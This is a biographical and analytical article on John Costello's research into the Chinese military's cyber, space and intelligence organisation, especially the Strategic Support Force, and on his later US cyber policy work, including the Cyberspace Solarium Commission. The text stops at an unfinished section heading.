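# John Costello: from China military analyst to US cyber policy official

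## The Navy, Congress and early research on China, to early 2018

John Costello is an American analyst of the Chinese military's cyber, space and information warfare who later held cyber policy posts at the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Commerce and the White House. He wrote publicly about how China's military organises its hacking and electronic warfare before he joined the part of the US government that has to deal with both.

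Most of what is known about Costello's early posts comes from short biographies that his employers and hosts published. *John Costello*, on the website of New America, a Washington think tank where he later held a fellowship, describes him as a US Navy veteran, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and an honours graduate of the Defense Language Institute who is fluent in Mandarin. The biographies don't give his rank or dates of service. His first listed civilian job was at the Center for Intelligence Research and Analysis, part of the defence contractor Defense Group Inc., where he studied Chinese cyber espionage, information warfare and intellectual property theft.

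By June 2016 he was working in Congress as a Congressional Innovation Fellow, under a TechCongress scheme that places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices. According to the scheme's biography of him, *John Costello*, he served with the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's information technology subcommittee and reported to the chairmen Jason Chaffetz and Will Hurd. The committee was then investigating the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's personnel files.

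Little is documented about his part in that inquiry. Describing his planned work, TechCongress listed the breach among the subjects he would be "pitching in on", along with encryption and security standards for federal agencies. New America later wrote that he "helped investigate" the breach. Both organisations had sponsored him, and neither attributes a particular interview, document or finding to him.

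By December 2016 he had moved to Flashpoint, a business risk intelligence firm, as senior analyst for cyber and East Asia, and he also held a cybersecurity fellowship at New America. *Mr. John Costello*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography of him for a February 2018 hearing, lists Flashpoint as a former employer. It gives his titles as New America fellow and executive director of the China Cyber and Intelligence Studies Institute, a non-profit that studies China's use of cyber and information as instruments of national power. He had been setting up the institute since at least June 2016. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced him on its page for the podcast *Quantum Hegemony* (CNAS, 2018) as the institute's former co-founder and director emeritus, but did not name another founder.

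Several of these biographies say he "established himself as a leading thinker" in cyber warfare while still in the Navy and the intelligence community. They use nearly the same wording, so the repetition doesn't strengthen the claim, and his published work is better evidence for it.

### The PLA before 2016

In these years Costello mainly studied China's military intelligence system, which China was dismantling as he wrote. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. Until the reforms that Xi announced in November 2015, the CMC ran most military intelligence through three numbered departments within the General Staff Department.

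The Second Department (2PLA) handled human sources and military attachés, and ran reconnaissance satellites and long-range drones. It was roughly equivalent to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but also did some of the work of the American imagery and satellite agencies. The Third Department (3PLA), the counterpart of the NSA, intercepted signals, managed some cryptographic systems and had become the PLA's chief cyber espionage arm. The Fourth Department (4PLA) handled jamming, collected radar and other electronic emissions, and carried out attacks meant to disrupt an enemy's computer networks. Some analysts thought it could also disrupt communications, navigation and radar satellites.

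The PLA kept network espionage and network attack in separate departments, although both start with breaking into someone else's system. The 4PLA needed its own network surveillance to choose targets. The services and the seven military regions each had similar lower-level units, and outsiders could not tell how much these coordinated with Beijing.

Costello's first article for *China Brief*, the Jamestown Foundation's journal on China, was published on 16 April 2015. *Chinese Views on the Information "Center of Gravity"* described space, cyber and electronic warfare in Chinese military thought as overlapping parts of one contest over the networks of satellites, sensors and command posts on which modern forces depend. He then wrote "Electronic Warfare and the Renaissance of Chinese Information Operations" with Peter Mattis, a specialist on Chinese intelligence who had edited *China Brief*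 from 2011 to 2013. It is chapter 6 of the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Military Strategy*. The next chapter, on network warfare, is by Joe McReynolds, an analyst at the Defense Group research centre where Costello had worked. When McReynolds and Wood introduced the book in May 2016, they presented it as a start on closing a gap in American understanding of Chinese strategy.

### The testimony of June 2016

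On 9 June 2016 Costello testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created to report on the security effects of relations with China. He shared the panel with Mattis and with Mark Stokes of the Project 2049 Institute. Costello's written statement, *Chinese Intelligence Agencies* (2016), mainly describes who spies for China and whom they answer to. It is more a synthesis than new research. Many of its footnotes cite articles by Mattis, and most of the detail on the three PLA departments comes from a reference work by Kevin Pollpeter and Kenneth Allen.

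Two ministries make up the civilian side of Chinese intelligence. The Ministry of State Security, formed in 1983, does counter-intelligence at home and non-military intelligence abroad. The Ministry of Public Security is the national police, and its databases and surveillance networks had made it a serious counter-intelligence service too. Both are formally part of the government, but Costello presumed that they took their real orders from a party body, the Central Political-Legal Affairs Commission. The military services answered to the CMC. He thought it unclear who set the agencies' priorities or who the final "customer" of their intelligence was, and he doubted that China had an intelligence community in the American sense.

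The best-documented part was the 3PLA. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five members of its Shanghai-based Unit 61398 over the theft of intellectual property. In 2015 the security firm ThreatConnect and Defense Group Inc., Costello's former employer, identified a hacker in Unit 78020, a technical reconnaissance bureau of the Chengdu Military Region. (Technical reconnaissance is the PLA's term for collecting intelligence from signals and computer networks.) The statement's text dates both events a year too early, but its footnotes give the correct dates.

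The reforms had made this structure less clear. A new Joint Staff Department had replaced the General Staff Department, and its Intelligence Bureau seemed to be the successor to the 2PLA, but Costello could not tell whether it had taken over the 2PLA's personnel or started afresh. He had almost no information on what had happened to the cyber missions of the 3PLA and 4PLA, which might have been changed, abolished or handed to the new Strategic Support Force. In his oral statement, printed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Intelligence Services and Espionage Operations* (2016), he said the cyber work might even move between the military and the Ministry of State Security, in either direction. He was more confident that removing the staff from the army's control should give the navy and other services access to reconnaissance satellites, and that putting cyber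 units under one command should make them more effective.

The thieves in the OPM breach took 21.5 million records, including fingerprints, personnel files and background investigations for security clearances. Costello wrote that the Ministry of State Security was believed to be either directly responsible or the "ultimate benefactor", evidently meaning beneficiary. This can't be read as the House investigators' conclusion, because his footnote cites a *Washington Post* article of June 2015, not anything from their inquiry, and he told the commissioners that he spoke for neither the Oversight Committee nor New America.

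Costello argued that the stolen data was a snapshot that would become outdated. He thought Chinese intelligence could use it to identify whom to pursue, and as a framework for organising newer material from later intrusions into communications firms, social media and data providers. He also expected fewer Chinese break-ins overall, but more skilful and longer-lasting ones, because central coordination would make planners more selective and a service that wants steady access has reason to stay hidden. He called this the "Russian" model. The evidence at the time was a marked drop in intrusions against American companies over the previous year and a half, though he was not sure that the pledge by Xi and President Obama against economic espionage would last.

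His recommendations addressed the weaknesses he saw. The OPM intruders had used a credential stolen from a contractor, KeyPoint Government Solutions, and Chinese hackers had taken documents on the F-22 and F-35 fighters from Boeing. The Defense Department had recently tightened its cybersecurity rules for contractors, and Costello asked Congress to extend similar rules to every contractor that uses or connects to federal systems. He wanted background investigations, especially for higher clearances, to cover social media and covert online activity. He also recommended that agencies and the military teach their staff to secure their accounts and check periodically that they had done so. This last proposal would clearly reduce privacy, a concern he addressed only briefly, telling the commissioners that the aim was not to control what people say online.

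### Quantum technology, with Elsa Kania

In December 2016 Costello and Elsa Kania, then an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group, published two articles in *China Brief* on quantum information science. The field uses two properties of very small systems, superposition and entanglement. A particle in superposition has no single definite state until somebody measures it. Entangled particles share a state, so measurements of them are correlated however far apart they are.

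Three technologies are based on this. In quantum key distribution, two parties use single particles of light to create a secret key, then encrypt an ordinary message with it. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one disturbs it, so an eavesdropper leaves traces that the parties can detect. Quantum computers replace the bit, which is either 0 or 1, with the qubit, which can be in a superposition of both. A large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could break much of the encryption now in common use. Quantum sensors measure time, motion, gravity or magnetic fields very precisely, which could let a submarine navigate without satellites.

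*Quantum Leap (Part 1)*, the first article, published in *China Brief*, describes the Chinese state's commitment to quantum technology. Funding went back to the 1990s, but Kania and Costello argued that Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA in 2013 made quantum research a matter of national security. China was most advanced in quantum communication. It had launched Micius, the world's first quantum satellite, in August 2016, and was finishing a fibre line of about 1,240 miles between Beijing and Shanghai for government and financial traffic. Quantum computing was still "relatively nascent". The most visible effort was a laboratory run by Alibaba with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which aimed to have 30 working qubits by 2020 and a prototype with 50 to 100 by 2030. Pan Jianwei, the physicist behind Micius, thought a fully programmable machine might be 30 to 50 years off. The article also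 repeats his view that 50 qubits could be enough to defeat conventional encryption. This is wrong by a wide margin, because a machine of that size may beat ordinary computers at some narrow task, but running Shor's algorithm against real keys takes a far larger one.

In *Quantum Leap (Part 2)*, published in *China Brief*, Kania and Costello argued that quantum technology threatened the intelligence collection, satellites and stealth aircraft on which American forces rely. Quantum networks would prevent American eavesdropping. With a quantum computer, perhaps built in secret, China could read traffic passing through US satellites and cables. Quantum radar might detect stealth aircraft, and a Chinese state defence company had just announced a prototype with a range of 100 kilometres. Success in one or two of these fields might give China an "offset", meaning a technical advance that cancels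 an opponent's existing superiority.

Kania and Costello warned in the article that official Chinese reports might exaggerate, and they cited the US Air Force's scientific advisers, who thought quantum key distribution added complexity without much improving security. They were less careful with PLA writers, and relayed without comment a Chinese professor's claim that quantum communication could work faster than light. This is impossible because neither party can choose the result of a measurement, so neither can use it to send a message. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that quantum radar "will not provide upgraded capability", according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Department of Defense Report on Military Applications for Quantum Computing*.

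Three months later, on 16 March 2017, Costello testified on the subject without Kania at a USCC hearing on computing, robotics and biotechnology. Costello's *Chinese Efforts in Quantum Information Science* (2017) reuses much of the two articles but is more sceptical. In December he and Kania had called secret Chinese codebreaking by quantum computer a "major, very real threat", but he told the commissioners that such fears, "though valid", were "largely overblown", because a general-purpose machine was at least a decade away and there was time to adopt encryption that would resist it. He also doubted that quantum communication would work in wartime, because the equipment is delicate and easy to jam. Over radio or open air, it might be useful only in peacetime. Attackers who can't break the encryption can also bypass it by exploiting faulty software or a careless employee.

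Costello ranked China first in quantum communication and behind the United States in quantum computing. Sensing was the hardest to judge because much of the work is probably secret, but he gave the advantage to the United States and other Western countries. He attributed China's gains to reliable funding. American funding rose and fell, and researchers left the field or went abroad. His best example was the Micius satellite. The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger had the expertise for a quantum satellite but could not get European funding to launch one, and Micius flew only when Pan, his former student, secured Chinese state money. Costello also cited a rise in Chinese patent applications, which is weaker evidence because, by his own account, the increased funding caused the rise.

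It follows from this diagnosis that blocking China would not help much, and he said explicitly that he was not asking for Chinese researchers to be shut out or Chinese firms punished. He made four recommendations to Congress:

- commission studies of quantum technology from the Government Accountability Office and from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment;
- pay for a public research centre on China's work in cybersecurity, quantum science and artificial intelligence;
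- consider reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science from 1972 to 1995;
- create an interagency commission to steady federal investment in strategic technologies.

The second of these described something close to the institute he was himself setting up.

CNAS's *Quantum Hegemony?* (2018), the longest version of the argument, appeared on 12 September 2018, after Costello had moved to Homeland Security. In it, Kania and Costello kept the "offset" thesis but expected a longer competition, "a marathon, not a sprint". They wrote that China had started late in quantum computing but could catch up in the long term. Its quantum networks might frustrate American eavesdropping but would probably remain open to exploitation by other means. They added that by moving its sensitive traffic to quantum networks early, China would also be protecting itself against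 a future codebreaking computer, while the United States had not yet deployed any equivalent protection at scale. They asked Washington to sustain research funding, try to attract and keep talent, and start working out how long a change to new encryption would take and what it would cost. Axios' *The U.S-China race for quantum dominance* (2018) opened with China's advantages and noted that the United States had yet to enact a quantum policy. Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act by the end of the year, and CNAS (2025) credits the act with raising federal research funding from $200 million to roughly $1 billion a year.

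The ranking of the two countries has proved more accurate than the military forecasts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025) still places the United States ahead in most quantum research and describes China as spending on an industrial scale, though China's private technology firms have since closed their quantum laboratories. According to CNAS (2026), quantum networking, where Costello ranked China first, is still far from delivering on its promise, while sensors for navigation without satellites could be in use within a few years.

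## Research on China's Strategic Support Force, from 2016 on

Xi Jinping created the Strategic Support Force (SSF) on 31 December 2015 to hold most of the PLA's space, cyber, electronic warfare and psychological warfare units. Chinese officials said very little about the force's composition. Costello spent the next three years piecing it together from public documents, and this work became his best-known research.

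### The first two articles, 2016

Costello first wrote about the force in *The Strategic Support Force*, which China Brief published on 8 February 2016, five weeks after the force was created. He had few sources beyond official statements and interviews with Chinese military commentators, chiefly Rear Admiral Yin Zhuo, who sat on two PLA advisory committees for cybersecurity. He predicted that the SSF would take over most of the high-technology parts of the old General Staff Department, including the 2PLA (intelligence), the 3PLA (signals and cyber espionage), the 4PLA (electronic warfare and network attack) and the whole Informatization Department, which ran the PLA's communications and defended its networks. He could not say whether it would also get the space launch sites or psychological operations. He also did not know who would command it in a war, though he suggested that it might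 both raise its own forces and lead them in operations.

Costello (2016) withdrew part of this in *The Strategic Support Force*, a 21 December update with the same main title. The 2PLA had stayed with the CMC's new Joint Staff Department, and only its satellite reconnaissance bureau had moved to the SSF. The Informatization Department seemed to have stayed as well. The launch sites had gone to the SSF, and the 3PLA looked like the core of its cyber headquarters. Costello knew least about electronic warfare. He guessed that the 4PLA might become a third headquarters beside those for space and cyber, which did not happen. He also guessed that the CMC might gather its communications units into a "Joint Information Support Force", and in April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force. He wrote that the piece would have been impossible without Elsa Kania's help.

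### How the monograph traced the units

The fullest account is *China's Strategic Support Force* (Costello and McReynolds 2018), a monograph that the National Defense University Press published on 2 October 2018. Costello wrote it with Joe McReynolds, the other co-founder of the China Cyber and Intelligence Studies Institute. They had presented an early version at a conference in Taipei in November 2017, and Costello finished his part before he joined Homeland Security. The press reissued the text in February 2019 as a chapter of *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA*.

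Costello and McReynolds assumed that the PLA reorganises mostly by moving whole units, renaming them and giving them new superiors, an idea Costello had first set out in December 2016 and called "bricks, not clay". A renamed unit usually keeps its building, its telephone number and its senior staff. They therefore searched hundreds of public tenders, contracts, articles and research papers for the same address, number or person under an old name and a new one. Each match suggested that the two names belonged to one unit, and a cluster of matches showed where a larger organisation had gone.

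Costello and McReynolds worked out whom a unit answered to partly from its military unit cover designator, a five-digit code that PLA units use in public instead of their real names. The SSF had the codes from 32001 to 32099, the CMC's own units had 31001 to 31999, and the army's began at 32100. After placing a unit, Costello and McReynolds assumed that it still did its old job, and used existing research on the old unit to work out what the SSF was for.

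The 4PLA was split between the CMC's Joint Staff Department and the SSF. In December 2016 a decorating firm announced a contract with Unit 31003, at 226 North Middle Fourth Ring Road in Beijing, which analysts already knew as the 4PLA's address. A June 2017 tender for refurbishing staff housing placed the Network-Electronic Bureau at the same address. The number 31003 belongs to the CMC's block of unit numbers, so the 4PLA's headquarters had become a bureau of the Joint Staff Department and had not joined the SSF. Other documents showed former 4PLA units working under SSF numbers.

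They traced people in the same way. Major General Mei Huabo was still political commissar of the 311 Base, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, in August 2016. That December, Chinese reports described him as commissar of an unnamed SSF base. A researcher who had published under the base's commercial cover name, China Huayi Broadcasting Company, also began listing the SSF as his employer.

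The method depends on what Chinese firms, universities and local governments put online. Costello and McReynolds wrote that they could fully confirm the move of only three of the 3PLA's twelve bureaus, and their table marks just one, the Seventh, as transferred and the rest as "assessed". They attributed the gaps to missing data, as their assumption would lead them to expect, but the documents don't show that this is the reason. Other researchers can't easily check the work, because in a note they offer the sources on specific units only to "qualified researchers upon request". A shared address also doesn't show whether two merged units work together, and Costello and McReynolds doubted that foreign observers could tell.

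One of their larger claims is that the PLA modeled the SSF on US Strategic Command. They based it on Costello's conversations with one unnamed PLA contact, not on this method.

### What they found

By 2018 the SSF's structure was fairly clear. It answered directly to the CMC and had two main branches of equal standing. The Space Systems Department ran almost everything the PLA did in space, including launch sites, tracking stations and satellites for communication, reconnaissance and navigation. Most of the department came from the former General Armament Department, which had managed military equipment. The Network Systems Department was essentially the 3PLA with a new name and a higher grade. It had also taken in network attack and electronic warfare units from the 4PLA, and probably the 311 Base. The Joint Staff Department was still responsible for defending the PLA's own networks.

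Costello and McReynolds wrote that one of the force's two roles was "information support", meaning it supplied the rest of the PLA with satellite images, communications, navigation and early warning. For example, the Rocket Force could fire a long-range missile, but it depended on the SSF to find the target, help guide the missile and assess the damage.

The other role was "information operations", which aim to paralyse an enemy's command system at the start of a war. The authors inferred from Chinese military texts how the emphasis might shift as a conflict develops. Before a crisis, the PLA would rely on psychological and electronic warfare, because jamming sends a signal without using up a hidden way into a network or starting open war. If war seemed inevitable, it would probably combine cyber attacks with missile strikes. In a long war, it would depend less on cyber attacks and more on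 jamming and missiles.

The reorganisation also put cyber espionage and cyber attack in one department. Both need the same reconnaissance, but a spy wants to keep access to an enemy's system for as long as possible, while an attacker may lose that access by using it. A single commander in charge of both could weigh the two uses against each other. In 2018 the reorganisation had still changed little in practice. The 3PLA and 4PLA had separate career paths, their planners had little experience of weighing espionage against attack, and the PLA appeared to have no doctrine for using force in cyberspace.

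Costello and McReynolds compared the SSF with US Strategic Command and Cyber Command. Strategic Command drew its forces from the army, navy, air force and marines. The SSF had no nuclear weapons, and it recruited and equipped the units it led in operations. Chinese commentators said this arrangement avoided the duplication and competition for money they saw in foreign militaries. Cyber Command had a narrower job than the SSF's Network Systems Department, which also handled electronic warfare. The Americans were trying to give Cyber Command some independence from the NSA without losing the agency's expertise, while China had the opposite problem of bringing its espionage and attack forces together.

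The authors found two features of the SSF puzzling. In the PLA, an organisation's grade determines whom it can command, and the SSF's staff department had the same grade as the space and cyber departments it was supposed to direct. The force also broke the rule behind Xi's reforms that the CMC leads, regional theatre commands fight and the services build forces. The most obvious explanation was that the arrangement was temporary and the PLA would later create joint commands for space and cyber. Alternatively, the CMC may have considered these capabilities too important to share out and wanted to keep them together under its own control. If so, the other services might never develop their own space and cyber forces.

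### The testimony of February 2018

Costello had given the USCC a shorter version of these findings on 15 February 2018. He adapted his written statement, *China's Strategic Support Force* (Costello, 2018), from the monograph, but only the statement makes recommendations to the United States.

He wanted more investment in electronic warfare, which he thought more reliable than cyber attack and less likely than a missile strike to escalate a conflict. He also wanted Cyber Command to prepare ways to "decapitate or dismantle" the SSF in a war. He acknowledged that Beijing might take such an attack as an attempt to disarm its nuclear forces, which depended entirely on the SSF for reconnaissance, targeting and guidance. He did not say how the United States could avoid that, which is a major weakness in the proposal.

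He also warned against a "fetish of the offense", because cyber weapons are too unreliable and too hard to demonstrate to deter an enemy as nuclear weapons do. He argued that better security at home would do more to deter attacks, since an enemy can't plan a war around a weakness that could be fixed at any time. He believed that China had not yet settled its policy on the use of force in cyberspace, so American behaviour over the next ten years could strengthen or weaken particular voices in Beijing.

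### Other accounts before the dissolution

Adam Ni and Bates Gill, of Macquarie University in Sydney, described much the same structure, including the odd grades, in *The People's Liberation Army Strategic Support Force*, a *China Brief* update of 29 May 2019. Their account is not wholly independent of the monograph, which they cited, though they also used many Chinese records from after it appeared. They disagreed with the monograph about cyber defence. They thought the SSF had probably taken over defence along with attack, mainly because PLA doctrine called for integrating the two.

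Costello also wrote two journal articles about the SSF with Kania, one in the *Cyber Defense Review* in 2018 and "Seizing the Commanding Heights" in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2021. PLA strategists use "commanding heights" for new areas of military competition such as space and cyberspace. The 2021 article covers a second, smaller reorganisation that followed the one described in the monograph. In this second reorganisation, the SSF set up new joint units under its own block of cover numbers.

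The force looked established by 2022, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* placed it "at the forefront" of China's strategic cyber operations.

### The dissolution in April 2024

On 19 April 2024 China abolished the SSF and replaced it with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, each directly under the CMC. The change surprised people who followed the PLA closely. Singer and Bruzzese wrote in *Farewell to China's Strategic Support Force. Let's Meet its Replacements* (2024) that the SSF had "seemed to just be coming into its own". J. Michael Dahm, a PLA specialist, called the change his biggest surprise of the year on the Mitchell Institute's podcast *Aerospace Advantage*.

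A week later *Planned Obsolescence*, a China Brief article on the Jamestown Foundation's list of Costello's articles, argued that the SSF was probably a temporary home from the start. The space, cyber and communications units had come from all over the PLA and were not ready to stand alone in 2015, so the CMC kept them in one "holding company" until they were.

The evidence is mostly problems that the PLA left unfixed. It never resolved the problem with grades, and the SSF never fitted a system in which services build forces and theatres fight. The space and cyber branches stayed largely separate and never seem to have set up bases at the level where they were meant to work together. The PLA could have changed all this in the smaller reorganisation of 2017 to 2019, but it built up each branch separately instead.

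This is plausible, but a failed merger would have left much the same evidence. The argument is also a considerable change from 2018, when Costello and McReynolds wrote that the SSF existed "first and foremost" to create synergies between different kinds of information warfare. *Planned Obsolescence* says the expected synergies between space and cyber "failed to materialize" and treats this as a sign that the PLA had not seriously tried for them.

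The article also says that a run of scandals in 2023 "likely served to accelerate" the dissolution, "if not prompt" it. Investigators were reportedly looking into corrupt procurement by the SSF's commander, Ju Qiansheng, and its former chief of staff, Li Shangfu, who had become defence minister. A Chinese spy balloon drifted over the United States, and Microsoft exposed hacks of American infrastructure that analysts suspected were the PLA's work. If these incidents did prompt the dissolution, the case for a long-standing plan is much weaker. *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, still treats the idea of a temporary holding ground as some analysts' opinion, which time may or may not confirm.

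Later events fit both 2018 explanations fairly well. The PLA replaced the SSF with something like joint commands for space and cyber, and *Planned Obsolescence* compares the new forces to the American functional commands. The CMC also tightened its control, because it now directs each force without a headquarters in between.

The article also resolves the disagreement over cyber defence. Between 2017 and 2019 the SSF absorbed the former Informatization Department's units, including the base that defended the PLA's networks, but kept them separate as a sort of third branch. Ni and Gill were therefore right that defence had moved to the SSF, although it had not merged with the offensive cyber units. Costello's February 2016 prediction about the Informatization Department, which he withdrew that December, also proved correct. The department's former units later became the Information Support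 Force.

### The successor forces

In *The Cyberspace Force*, Costello (2025) returned to tracing units, using a larger collection of documents that included thousands of recruitment notices, tenders, research papers and news reports. *China Brief* published the article, which he wrote alone, on 25 April 2025.

He found that the Cyberspace Force had organised most of its intelligence collection into five Technical Reconnaissance Bases, with headquarters in Nanjing, Guangzhou, Chengdu, Shenyang and Beijing. Each base roughly matches a theatre command and supports it, but answers to the Cyberspace Force. The CMC can therefore decide what intelligence the theatres and services see, and Costello suspected that this was part of the purpose.

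A sixth organisation, the Cyberspace Operations Base in Beijing, handles cyber attack, electronic warfare, psychological warfare and related research. One of its research units appears to be a renamed part of the old 54th Research Institute. US authorities charged members of that institute in February 2020 over the theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax. The base's electronic warfare unit has been building sites for tracking and jamming satellites, including new ones in Tibet and on Hainan island.

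These findings weaken the assumption behind the monograph. To create the regional bases, the PLA "broke and reforged" existing units. The SSF split up the navy's two reconnaissance bureaus, one for the northern and eastern coast and one for the south, whose areas did not match the new theatres. The northern and eastern bureau's old headquarters now belongs to the Central base, and most of the units once under it belong to the Eastern base. The SSF also abolished the 3PLA's Sixth Bureau in Wuhan, which the monograph had listed as probably transferred, and gave much of it to the Eastern base.

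In 2018 Costello and McReynolds took an old cover number as a hint that a unit had not yet been reorganised. By 2025 Costello thought the SSF had been conserving its limited supply of numbers and preferred units to keep their old ones, so an old number was weak evidence that a unit had not been reorganised.

The names are also unreliable. *Planned Obsolescence* uses "Information Technology Force" for the communications branch, but Costello gives it as one of several names for the Cyberspace Operations Base. Another is "Cybersecurity Base", which Ni and Gill had found in 2019 and listed without describing its function. Costello could not explain the variety but suggested that it came from secrecy.

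He believes the operations base is a likely reason PLA hacking has become more skilful and disciplined. Before the reforms, the PLA was known for "smash and grab" thefts of commercial secrets, and its units each developed their own tools. The units can now share tools, and they concentrate on military intelligence and preparing attacks on American infrastructure. This fits his February 2018 testimony, in which he told the USCC to expect more disciplined forces that used common tools and prepared for war. But, as he notes, the Xi–Obama agreement on economic espionage came at about the same time as the reforms, so it is hard to know how much the reorganisation contributed.

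The article's subtitle calls the force "a bellwether for conflict". Costello reasons that any war China plans for will begin with cyber operations, so the force's preparations should show which wars Beijing expects. He argues this only briefly, and most of the article covers the units' locations and former names.

*PLA Military Aerospace Force*, his article on the space branch, appeared in China Brief later in 2025 and makes a similar claim. The Aerospace Force has brought together the PLA's space surveillance, targeting and anti-satellite weapons so that it can use them quickly in any conflict. Costello takes this as a sign that Beijing anticipates fighting over Taiwan or in the South China Sea, but the structure is better evidence of what the PLA wants to be able to do than of what it expects to happen. The article is also more definite about anti-satellite weapons than the 2018 monograph,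 in which Costello and McReynolds could not tell whether the SSF had any responsibility for anti-satellite missiles.

The new arrangement was still in place in 2026. *PLA Aerospace Power*, a primer from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes a PLA of four services and four "strategic arms", with the Aerospace Force in charge of military space operations. The fourth arm is the Joint Logistics Support Force, which dates from 2016.

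## Homeland Security, the Solarium Commission and Commerce, 2018 to January 2021

Costello spent most of the next three years in government jobs. Government reports and rules appear under an institution's name, so his share in them is harder to judge than his share in the research on China. The main evidence is again the biographies that later employers published.

### Homeland Security

Costello joined the Department of Homeland Security sometime between February 2018, when he testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and September 2018. He worked in the National Protection and Programs Directorate, which helped federal civilian agencies and the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, protect their networks. In November 2018, a law turned the directorate into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had much the same duties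 but a clearer name and higher standing in the department.

His title was director of strategy, policy and plans. The department's headquarters has a separate office with almost the same name, led by an under secretary. Costello was also a senior adviser, but his biographies differ on whom he advised. CNAS and WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm where he later worked, say he advised the director of CISA. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, says he advised the assistant secretary for cybersecurity and communications, who ran the directorate's cyber work.

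The foundation's version is probably right for at least the first months, because CISA and its director's post did not yet exist when Costello arrived. The assistant secretary's title disappeared in the reorganisation. He may have advised both officials in turn, or CNAS may have used the agency's newer name for the whole period. None of these biographies credits him with a particular strategy or decision at Homeland Security.

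### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

In 2019 Costello moved to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, where he stayed until 2020, according to MeriTalk's *Costello Named Chief of Staff at Office of the National Cyber Director*. Congress had created the commission in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 to determine what strategy would defend the United States against cyberattacks "of significant consequences", and what policies and laws that strategy would need. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, co-chaired it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* puts the membership at 14 and the authorised spending at $4 million.

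The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) took its name and method from Project Solarium, a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival strategies towards the Soviet Union. Each of the commission's three task forces developed a different approach: disrupting and punishing attackers, defending well enough to make attacks fail, or building international norms and ties that encourage restraint. The task forces held more than 300 meetings over five months, and outside "red teams" then looked for faults in their plans. On 25 October 2019, the task forces defended the plans before the commissioners at Fort McNair in Washington, using scenarios in which hackers attacked a hypothetical country and its allies. The commissioners assessed each strategy, and the staff then revised the recommendations.

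Costello was a senior director and led Task Force Two. CNAS (2021) credits him with leading the commission's work on cybersecurity, resilience and supply chain security. Those subjects fit the defensive approach, so his task force almost certainly developed it.

The final strategy, "layered cyber deterrence", was published in March 2020 and combines all three approaches. Deterrence means convincing attackers that an attack would do them more harm than good. In the first layer, the United States and its allies shape behaviour by agreeing on norms and enforcing them through sanctions, law enforcement and diplomacy. In the second, government and business deny attackers any benefit by removing weaknesses and preparing to recover quickly. In the third, the United States penalises attackers, with military force if necessary. This layer includes "defend forward", a Pentagon policy of tracking and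 disrupting hostile hackers before they strike. The commissioners extended the policy from military operations to every tool of government.

The commissioners gave priority to the second layer because private companies own most of the networks, and a harder target forces an attacker to spend more money or use up hidden access. Costello had made a similar argument in his February 2018 testimony. The commissioners also conceded that the success of the whole strategy is hard to confirm, because an enemy that doesn't attack may have held back for reasons other than deterrence.

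### Three recommendations

The March 2020 report made 82 recommendations. Three of them illustrate the work on resilience and supply chains, though the report does not attribute proposals to individual staff members.

The first was a "Continuity of the Economy" plan. Washington had planned since the Cold War to keep the government running after a nuclear strike, but had no equivalent plan to restart the economy after a major cyberattack. The planners would identify the systems that move essential goods and services around the country, including bulk electricity, payments, cloud computing, pipelines and freight, and the companies that run them. They would then decide which to restore first, which systems needed an offline or analogue backup, and what data the country should store in protected form, possibly with allies. The commissioners acknowledged that the plan would leave out many industries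 and that most citizens could not count on government help straight after such an attack. Congress ordered the plan in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto.

The commission also proposed a "Cyber State of Distress" for incidents too serious for routine federal help but not serious enough for a national emergency declaration. Declaring one would release money from a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which CISA would direct and the Federal Emergency Management Agency would administer. The money would go to additional federal responders and private security firms on standby contracts, not to victims, and officials could use it before an expected attack or after one. The threshold was loose, since an incident could qualify by harming "public confidence" or by being part of a series of smaller incidents. Congress adopted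 most of this in the infrastructure act of November 2021, which allows the secretary of homeland security to declare a "significant incident" and draw on a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund.

The third proposal was an industrial strategy for information and communications technology (ICT). The commissioners argued that banning untrusted suppliers such as the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei would not be enough, and could hold back the American economy if nobody else made the equipment. They wanted the government to identify where the country relied on foreign adversaries for critical technology, then pay for production at home or in allied countries where the market would not provide it. Only parts of this proposal became law. The 2021 defence act authorised grants for semiconductor factories, and the CHIPS and Science Act funded them in August 2022. The commission was not solely responsible for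 this, because members of Congress had introduced the semiconductor bill separately.

Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, found that the government had fully implemented about 35 percent of the 82 recommendations, down from 48 percent a year earlier. It was the first substantial reversal in five years of these reports. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations that had counted as implemented had lost that status, which Ma blamed on budget and staff cuts, among other causes. The commission wanted CISA to run much of its programme, but the White House had proposed cutting the agency's budget by nearly 17 percent and its workforce by about a third. The percentages measure adoption, not results, because a recommendation counts as implemented once a law, an executive order or some other definitive action puts it into effect. The report also comes from the project that campaigns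 for the recommendations.

One of the failed proposals was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which Costello had also recommended in 2017. Ma reports that Congress still relies on two research bodies, which she considers inadequate.

### The supply chain paper

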